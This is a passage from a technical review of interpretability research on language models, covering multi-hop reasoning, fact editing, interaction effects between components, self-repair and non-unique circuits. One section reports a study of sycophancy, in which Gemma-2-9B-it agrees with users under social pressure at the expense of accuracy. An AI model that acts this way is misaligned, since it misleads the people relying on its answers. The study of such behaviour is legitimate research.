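On four-hop questions in Llama, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity, which the hop-aligned hypothesis rules out. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. For each question, they discarded the 90% of generated texts least similar to it, in case these were noise, and the inversion remained. When they instead applied the 90% cut across the whole dataset, the gap nearly disappeared (5.9 against 5.8).

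On average, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity only in Llama, and only on four-hop questions. GPT-J's averages never show this order, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly. Llama's results on individual questions are more mixed. Where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many facts related to the prompt, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant ones. Several routes to the answer operate at once, and their contributions add up:

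P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(route | prompt) × P(answer | route, prompt)

The model may combine more than one route to the answer. One route works through the intermediate steps in order. Another recalls the answer directly from the words of the prompt, and could make the answer readable in the model's activations before any intermediate result. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any order in which the answer and intermediate results appear, because the routes can be given different weights. Supporting it would require evidence that the early trace of the answer affects the model's output.

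An entity can be readable from an activation without the network using it, so Liu and colleagues corrupted single activations in a noising experiment and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than corrupting them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama, corrupting early layers at the end of the prompt did much less damage. The causal evidence for the direct route is therefore stronger in GPT-J, which shows no inversion on four hops, than in Llama, the model that shows the inversion.

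Readings at such shallow layers are also doubtful. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common names there, such as countries and cities, which sometimes match an entity by accident. Because the method tries many combinations of layers and samples, a single early match is enough to make an entity seem to appear early. The Jacobian lens is noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network, and layers 4 to 6 of 32 fall well inside that range. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tools and models differ and Patchscopes reads early layers better than the logit lens does.

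Noise that affected both entities equally would put the answer first in at most half of the questions, so it can't explain the 70%. Noise that affected them unequally could explain it, if final answers are common names more often than first bridges are. Swapping each bridge in turn would be a better test. If Llama solves a four-hop question hop by hop, replacing the first bridge should change every later entity, including the answer, whereas the answer should stay the same if Llama mainly recalls it directly.

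### Several candidates and shortcuts

The hop-aligned hypothesis also assumes that the network selects one bridge entity before starting the next hop. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found signs that it keeps several candidates active. When they asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana, the middle layers raised the scores of several colours, including yellow, brown and green. The scores of the matching letters then rose in the later layers, in roughly the same order.

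They modelled the second hop as a single matrix that converts scores for all the candidate bridges into scores for all the possible answers:

answer scores = Q₂ × bridge scores

The matrix Q₂ depends only on the type of question, not on the subject. Using 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, Shalev and colleagues fitted one such matrix for each of 14 question types and tested it on questions they had left out. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the scores for 117 countries predicted, on average, more than half of the variance in the final answer scores. The country scores predicted the answers better than the answers' own middle-layer scores did.

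If this is how the models work, the hops still happen in order, but each one operates on a set of possibilities. Turning off Texas might leave other states active, so a successful swap has to both suppress the alternatives and insert a new bridge. But Shalev and colleagues did not test whether the candidates cause the answers. The word "banana" could raise the scores of "yellow" and "y" independently, although this would not easily explain why the rankings of several colours and letters match.

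A model can also use a *shortcut* that skips the bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended bridge is 1984. But a model could correctly answer "United States" without working out the year if that name often appears with either "Scarlett Johansson" or the Olympics in its training data.

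Correct answers alone are therefore weak evidence of latent reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when the questions no longer allowed such direct associations. The bridge tended to be readable when models reasoned through it and absent when they took a shortcut.

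Biran and colleagues tried to screen out shortcuts by deleting parts of each question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question. This removed 10–14% of their dataset, depending on the model. The test catches simple associations with the song or the relation but misses shortcuts that need the whole phrase. A model can also use a shortcut and genuine hops together; both appeared in the graph for the Dallas question. In such cases, a circuit that contains only the two-step path may reproduce the right answer but leave out part of what the model does.

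### How many hops fit in one pass

Each component can only use what earlier layers have written, so a chain of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least as many layers as steps. In practice it needs more, because a single step may take several layers.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) shows how the number of layers limits the number of reasoning steps in one forward pass. It studies a 6-layer network trained to find paths through trees. The input lists the connections in a 16-node tree and names a starting point and a goal. To choose the right branch at the start, the network works backwards from the goal. The first layer links the two nodes in each connection, and each later layer moves one step closer to the starting point, so the network can take at most five steps.

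To check this, the researchers replaced the output of the attention head in one layer with that head's output on a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding step. For paths of up to five steps, the network's performance barely changed, so the heads were doing what the researchers had inferred.

The network could still find longer paths. It worked backwards from several nodes at once, stored the partial paths at different positions in the text, and joined them at the end. When this was not enough, it used a simple rule based on whether the next nodes were dead ends. The limit therefore applies to steps that must happen in sequence, and a network can partly get around it by doing other steps in parallel.

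On these longer paths, the heads in the last two layers behaved differently than on short ones. A map of the network based only on short paths would therefore have been partly wrong. This is a bigger problem for localisation than having more components would be, because the same component's role changes with the length of the chain.

Pan and colleagues also review theoretical work on the limit. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve certain problems whose chain of dependent steps grows with the input, such as deciding whether two points in an arbitrarily large graph are connected. Training is a separate obstacle, because the data needed to learn latent reasoning over k hops can grow exponentially with k, although starting with easier questions reduces the amount. Writing out the reasoning eases the depth limit because each token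 adds a forward pass.

Limited depth alone probably doesn't explain why large models fail on two-hop questions. Biran and colleagues studied such failures in Llama 3 8B and found that, when the answer became readable at all, it did so at layer 17 of 32 on average, with many layers remaining. More likely, the later layers lack a usable copy of the necessary fact, as in the small trained networks.

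### Why edits to one fact do not spread

This also helps explain why edits to a single fact often fail to change the answers that depend on it. For example, a model edited to answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of Texas may still answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

There are at least two possible reasons. First, ROME, the editing method described earlier, changes the output of one MLP when the subject of the fact appears in the prompt. The Dallas question never mentions Texas. The network computes "Texas" internally, perhaps only after the edited layer has run, and upper layers may then look up the capital in an unedited copy of the fact. Second, the edit did not remove the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

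Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 edits from MQuAKE in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* to measure how often editing a fact also changed the model's answers to multi-step questions that depend on it. After each edit, they asked for the changed fact directly, then asked questions that needed it as one step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL.

| Editing method | Direct question | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
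|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning across the whole model | 52.9 | 42.0 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| CaKE, trained on extra multi-hop examples | 76.7 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 |
| MCircKE, restricted to a circuit | 73.9 | 64.8 | 39.0 | 45.5 |

ROME's average over all the multi-hop questions was only 12.5%. But models also struggle to combine facts that nobody has edited. By Liu and colleagues' counts for MQuAKE, GPT-J correctly answered only 408 (33%) of the 1,250 multi-hop questions for which it got every individual hop right. On four-hop questions the rate was 19%. These figures come from a different set-up, so they give only a rough baseline, but they suggest that a good part of the gap comes from an existing weakness in latent reasoning rather than from the edit.

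Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, tries to edit the whole chain. It estimates how much each connection contributes to a multi-hop question, keeps the top few thousand connections as a circuit, and trains small changes to the weights in that circuit only. Their analysis of GPT-2 Large shows why editing the place where a fact is recalled may not be enough. They examined one two-hop question closely and found that the components active on it but not on the matching single-hop question were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Across 100 questions, heads that mainly affected the bridge tended to come earlier than those that mainly affected the answer, although many affected both.

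The improvement over both ROME and fine-tuning the whole model is large, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning happens in the circuit. Zhao and colleagues find the circuit using the original version of the full chain, so their method has information that ROME lacks about which facts will be combined. On GPT-J, the circuit-based method reached 59.3% on multi-hop questions, compared with 56.3% for CaKE, which trains on examples of multi-hop reasoning without picking out a circuit. Most of the benefit there may come from preparing the model for chains of facts, regardless of which components are changed.

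More specifically, the two-copies explanation predicts that edits like ROME's should spread better when the changed fact is the first hop, because its subject appears in the prompt, than when it is a later hop, because the network has to produce that subject internally. Grouping the results by the edited fact's position in the chain, as well as by chain length, would test this directly.

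## Interactions: when the effects of parts do not add up

Each later step of reasoning uses the output of an earlier one, so the measured effect of one component depends on what other components are doing. Noising and denoising can therefore give different results for the same component. In the invented Colosseum example, the head had a noising effect (NIE) of 1 and a denoising effect (PIE) of 4. The gap between them is an *interaction*, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

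### The term inside the noising effect

NIE measures a component's effect while the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and PIE measures it while the rest runs on the corrupted one. Their difference is the interaction term, INT:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

It follows that

NIE = PIE + INT

For the Colosseum head, INT = 1 − 4 = −3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret PIE as the effect that travels through the component alone, because everything that bypasses the component keeps its corrupted value. They interpret INT as the amount by which this effect grows or shrinks when the rest of the network has its clean values. Noising, the usual way to rank components, measures only the sum of PIE and INT.

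Two toy networks show how misleading this can be. Each has two parts, A and B, which take the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The AND network outputs 1 only if both parts are 1, while the OR network outputs 1 if at least one part is 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 0 | 1 |
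| NIE of A | 1 | 0 |
| PIE of A | 0 | 1 |
| INT of A | +1 | −1 |

B has the same values as A. A researcher who only used noising would call both parts essential in the AND network and both irrelevant in the OR network, and one who only used denoising would conclude the opposite. Neither has made an experimental mistake. They disagree because the effect of A depends on the state of the rest of the network, so it can't be described by a single number.

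### Pairs, larger groups and chains

Researchers usually ablate components in sets, for instance when they test whether a circuit is faithful. For two parts, the loss from ablating both is

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the *cross-interaction*. In the AND network the joint effect is 1 and the single effects sum to 2, so xINT is −1. In the OR network the joint effect is again 1 but the single effects sum to 0, so xINT is +1. These signs are the reverse of INT's. A cross-interaction measures how A's effect changes once B is corrupted, while INT measures how it changes when the surroundings go from corrupted to clean.

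For a larger set, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of all the NIEs plus one cross-interaction term for every group of two or more members. A group's term is its joint effect minus its members' NIEs and the terms for all smaller groups inside it.

Now take a pure chain of four parts, each of which passes on the value it receives from the one before. Ablating any one of them turns the output from 1 to 0, so each has an NIE of 1 and the single effects sum to 4. Ablating all four also costs only 1. In the expansion, each of the six pairs contributes −1, each of the four triples +1, and the group of four −1:

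4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1

The effects are about as far from additive as possible, yet each step happens in exactly one part, and a researcher could correctly identify which. Steps can therefore be localised even when effects are not additive, but the single effects cannot be treated as shares of the behaviour, since four parts cannot each account for all of it. INT can also miss a dependency, as it does in this chain. Restoring any one link in a corrupted run restores the output, because the later links recompute their values, so PIE is also 1 and INT is 0 for every part. Only joint ablation reveals that the parts depend on each other.

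The signs of the interactions could help show how a model answers the two-hop questions discussed earlier. If some components turn Dallas into Texas, others turn Texas into Austin, and nothing else supplies the answer, the two groups form a chain and their cross-interaction should be negative. If the model also has a direct association from Dallas to Austin, ablating both that association and the two-step route should do more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

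### Why transformers produce interactions

Interactions arise when later layers process the sum of outputs in the residual stream nonlinearly, through attention, MLPs and normalisation, rather than from the addition itself. This processing combines a patched head's output with whatever bypassed that head.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the function that computes the output Y from the residual stream at that point. Then

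INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so INT is zero if the later layers act like a linear function on this region. The toy networks fit the formula. The mixed second derivative is 1 for AND, which is m × b, and −1 for OR, which is m + b − m × b. Both inputs change by 1, so INT is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

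The bound also explains why interactions are easy to overlook. If the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, both changes are small, so INT must be small too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE, then compared the rankings. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification (IOI), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, it fell to 0.15, meaning the two rankings were almost unrelated.

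Choosing similar prompts is a poor remedy because it hides the interaction along with the components that a researcher would want to find. When the corrupted prompt only swaps Mary and John, it still repeats a name, so the heads that detect the repetition respond to both prompts in much the same way. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising, although one of them ranks second when the names are unrelated.

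Benchmarks can also fail to test for interactions. Some use small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from human-written code, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such networks, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Doing well on these networks therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions in trained models.

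### The IOI circuit, measured again

The 26-head IOI circuit is a good test of what INT detects because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the role of each head, partly by ablating heads in groups. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
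|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Neither noising (NIE) nor denoising (PIE) alone would recover the circuit. L9H9 is the strongest name mover, yet nearly nine-tenths of its effect disappears when the rest of the network is clean. L9H6 also copies the answer, but noising makes it look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model. Denoising ranks both heads correctly, but its top 26 includes only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Noising puts all nine in its top 26. The difference arises partly because the corrupted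 prompt contains other names, so a head can direct attention to the right position and the name there will still be wrong.

INT measures how a head interacts with everything else at once, and cross-interactions show which other heads matter. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that feed into it, as expected for heads that work in a chain. Of the backup heads, L10H2 does act as a backup, since its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the three name movers are removed. L10H10 barely responds to their removal, although its negative INT had suggested that it was a backup too.

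The oddest result concerns whole groups. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. The other 118 heads account for the discrepancy. With the circuit intact, removing them costs 1.44. With the circuit already gone, removing them raises the score by 1.08, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. Treating the circuit and the rest as two parts, the cross-interaction is −2.52:

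4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

The 1.44 is a faithfulness score, so it reflects the other heads' behaviour only while the circuit is running.

A small group of components can have both positive and negative interactions. On the task of naming a year later than a given one, ablating the layer 1 MLP in GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Both also depend on the layer 0 MLP, and their interactions with it are negative, meaning that the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Earlier work had described these MLPs mainly as a chain.

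### Self-repair

In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it, so by that test Suzy's throw made no difference. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. An ablation experiment applies the same test to a component of a network, and it wrongly suggests that the component played no part if another one produces the same effect once the first is removed.

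McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of *self-repair* in a 7-billion-parameter language model. On factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also harms any later layer that uses it.

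To see why, they recomputed every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. In their examples, when they ablated an important attention layer, one later attention layer contributed much more, which partly compensated for the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and these lowered it less after the ablation, which also limited the drop in that logit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the IOI backups, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot fully explain this kind of compensation.

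Some self-repair comes from normalisation, without any backup component. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the stream by its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the division makes every remaining contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair.

Layers also counteract each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The correction grows with the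 size of the contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore leaves the next layer with less to undo, and this alone may make the loss look smaller.

GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern. Most detailed measurements of interactions come from GPT-2 small, so interactions in newer models may differ in size.

### Removing the backups as well

Researchers can detect backups by removing them together with the components they replace. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the name movers in the IOI circuit. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and the table shows how much each ablation lowered it.

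| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects roughly add up within each group but not across the two groups. More than half of the joint effect of 1.30 comes from the interaction between the groups. Effects were approximately additive for random sets of the same size, so this interaction is not a general consequence of removing eleven heads at once.

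Gong and colleagues also prove that ordinary measurements can miss a backup altogether. In the OR formula m + b − m × b, let m be a primary component with the value 1. The output is then 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A component with no connection to the output would give exactly the same readings. The two differ only once m is gone. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with the primary set S present and with S removed, and scores the growth in its effect:

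score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The change in u's effect equals the sum of the interactions between u and every subset of S. The method therefore measures their total without testing each subset, but it cannot separate the individual interactions. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 284 evaluations over a batch of prompts.

The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The figure rose to 98% when they held the normalisation steps fixed, so rescaling does not explain these backups.

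The ranking was good overall, but only four of its eight highest-scoring heads were among the eight known backups. The list of known backups may be incomplete, so Gong and colleagues tested the heads directly. They removed the name movers and held the eight selected heads at their values from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The selected heads evidently do compensate, because holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads.

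The evidence outside this circuit is much weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to supply the primary set, so it can complete a partly known circuit but cannot discover one from scratch.

### The size of the search

Without a known primary set, a researcher would have to search through combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but testing pairs is not always enough. If three components can each produce the answer alone, ablating any one or two of them has no effect. The heads form 487,344 triples and 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets of all sizes, before counting MLPs or individual neurons. Nobody can test every subset, but researchers may not need to. Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating a group that they already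 had reason to think worked together.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, offer a more general reply. They borrow the idea of holding part of the situation fixed from philosophical work on pre-emption. If Billy's rock is fixed as missing, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, which matches the common-sense view that her throw broke it. In a network, the fixed part is a set of *witnesses*, which are later components held at their values from the starting run so that they cannot compensate. Under ordinary noising, the backup name movers in the IOI circuit scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. Averaging over many choices of witnesses reversed the order, with 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

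Their search method, JuntaLearner, avoids listing subsets by learning which ones are worth testing:

1. Every head starts with the same adjustable score.
2. The program draws sets of heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores.
3. For each set, it can pin some later heads outside the set as witnesses.
4. It gives the heads in the set their corrupted values and measures how much of the behaviour is lost.
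5. It adjusts the scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.
6. It repeats this with smaller and smaller sets. Large sets catch a component together with its backups, and small ones help to tell the members apart.
7. It ranks the heads by the adjustments recorded during training, and the top of the ranking is the circuit.

The test covered five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Necessity is the performance lost when the circuit is ablated, and specificity is that loss minus the damage to the other tasks. All scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better.

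| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| One head at a time, ranked by NIE | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| One head at a time, ranked by size of NIE, ignoring its sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on noising one head at a time. The top row shows higher scores, but it uses the best settings for each task and measure separately, which makes the method look better than it is. Simply keeping the sign of each head's effect improves results more than the whole search does. Witnesses, the most original part of the method, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 they improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. Training on large sets first worked better on every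 model than training on single heads throughout, so considering components together has some benefit.

Interactions may still be important in practice despite these results, because a ranking can score well if its top heads disrupt or support a task, even when it misrepresents how the heads relate to one another. JuntaLearner doesn't report those relations either. Its clearest advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising all 1,024 heads one at a time. At that rate, noising every pair would take about five weeks. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than single-head noising.

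### Beyond templated tasks

Few measurements of interactions come from newer models or from behaviours that matter in practice. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for an IOI circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ablated parts of it by editing weights rather than patching activations. Components in different layers interacted measurably in three of the five cases tested. This suggests that interactions also occur outside GPT-2 and without patching, but the study tested only five cases, all on IOI.

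Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They put Gemma-2-9B-it under social pressure to agree in 948 situations, mostly by instructing it to adopt a persona that agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They ablated attention heads individually and in groups, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed.

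For the warm persona, ablating certain pairs of heads moved the probabilities 1.4 to 1.7 times as far as the sum of their individual effects. Other pairs moved them only 0.16 to 0.28 times as far. Jain and colleagues call the first kind synergistic and the second redundant, meaning that the heads back each other up.

The measurements do not support these labels well. If two parts back each other up, removing both should have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as in the OR network and among the name movers. But in all three "redundant" pairs, removing both heads changed the probabilities less than removing one of them did. Two heads that push the output in opposite directions would produce this result.

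A further difficulty is that, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads shift the logits by equal amounts, and their effects on the logits add up exactly. The joint KL divergence is then about twice the sum of the separate ones if the shifts point the same way, and zero if they point in opposite directions. The ratio of the joint divergence to that sum can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 2 without any interaction in the logits. Every pair that Jain and colleagues report falls in that range, so the ratios don't establish that the heads interact, though they may well do so.

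The result for a larger group of heads is easier to interpret. Ablating the ten highest-priority heads together produced only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer, depending on the persona. Most of the layer's effect on sycophantic answers therefore comes from outside those ten heads, however they interact.

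## Many different circuits for the same behaviour

*Non-uniqueness* means that one trained network contains several circuits for the same behaviour, each of which passes the usual tests. These circuits are all present in normal operation, unlike a backup head, which starts to matter when researchers remove the head it replaces. The circuit a researcher reports may therefore depend on the search method, the prompts or a random seed. Adding an idle connection to a circuit is enough to make a second one, so the serious cases are those where the circuits share very little.

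### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every candidate circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

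For each of the 85 circuits, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, so that the gates' values matched the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, so choosing one circuit would not determine what it computes. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network so that they matched it perfectly under intervention, with 159 such mappings in total.

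When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these toy networks but also performs far more tasks, so these results don't predict how many circuits it contains.

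### Two circuits for IOI that share 96 connections

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of GPT-2 small, but researchers can search for one that differs from those they already have. Chen and colleagues did this for IOI, treating the network as about 32,500 connections between components. They built on a search method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. It learns a *mask*, an on/off setting for every connection, and leaves the network's weights alone:

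1. Each connection e gets an adjustable score l, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. With some random noise added, this number decides whether the connection is on.
2. The program runs the network with every other connection set to zero.
3. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the circuit answers correctly, has few connections, and leaves behind a remainder that cannot tell the right name from the wrong one.
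4. It saves the finished circuit as R and starts again, now with a penalty for reusing the connections in R.

The full objective is

loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

overlap = (1 / number of connections) × Σ σ(l), summed over the connections in R

The weights λ set how much each goal counts. The overlap term is Chen and colleagues' addition, which they call *repulsion*.

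The search produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without repulsion, two circuits found from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, so the search tends to pick some connections over others, but it can succeed without doing so. On eight other tasks, repulsion also produced pairs of accurate circuits, with overlaps of 5–11%.

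Chen and colleagues then collected 20 IOI circuits, which averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random sets of the same size would together cover about 14,000 connections, and almost certainly none would appear in all 20. The circuits therefore vary a great deal but still favour certain parts of the network.

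The two circuits are also not two complete mechanisms running side by side. Removing the smaller circuit leaves the rest of the network in place, including 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to the larger circuit, or that circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. The search had also rewarded circuits whose removal disables the network. Chen and colleagues describe the alternative circuits as active during normal operation, but their test of each circuit switches off about 96% of the connections, so it can't show this directly.

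### A circuit with three connections

The 11 common connections alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched within them for the smallest working circuit and found one with three connections that scored 86.7%. In this circuit, the input feeds the first MLP, which feeds the values of one attention head, which feeds the output.

The head is L10H7, one of the negative name movers in the original IOI circuit, which lower the logit of the names they attend to. In the three-connection circuit it receives no input that could direct its attention, so it attends equally to every earlier token. This may explain the score, because John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once, so the head would lower John's logit more than Mary's. In the intact model, the same head lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves the task by a method that the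 model does not use.

Chen and colleagues tested whether any of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three-step chain alone can't explain this, because removing one connection already breaks the chain, so removing a second should make no difference.

They also barred the search from using the three connections. The search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mixture of prompts. When they split the prompts by whether the right name came first or second, the search again found small, accurate circuits for each group. They take this as evidence that no component is essential to IOI. But the split makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without detecting which name is repeated.

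### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others. Many parts of the network then write into the same space, and different combinations can add up to nearly the same result.

Their proof uses only the adding up. Suppose that each connection e contributes a fixed vector s(e) to the outputs on a set of test prompts. Then

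output of circuit C ≈ reference output + Σ s(e), summed over the connections in C

We can divide the possible outputs into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and produce nearly the same outputs. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in one cell must also have little overlap. Small differences in output don't matter as long as the right answer leads by a wide enough margin.

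This argument makes non-uniqueness plausible but doesn't establish it for GPT-2. The counting shows that two circuits agree with each other, but the proof assumes that they agree with the full model. The proof also leaves out normalisation and treats the network as linear, although the measured interactions between IOI heads are large.

The number of cells is a further problem because each prompt multiplies it. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 connections and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each prompt only doubles the number of cells, 156 prompts give as many cells as circuits, and the guarantee disappears. The finer graph in the experiments allows far more circuits, but the guarantee still weakens with more prompts, so it could be that few circuits pass a demanding enough test.

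Chen and colleagues found similar evidence with another mask-learning method. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6% when circuits had to match the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. At least part of the variety therefore comes from setting too weak a requirement for circuits.

### One mechanism with many descriptions

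Two circuits can also look different while carrying out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the sixth. Four conditions each used words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The rule is the same in every condition, so a circuit that appears only for rare words would suggest that the model has a separate mechanism for them.

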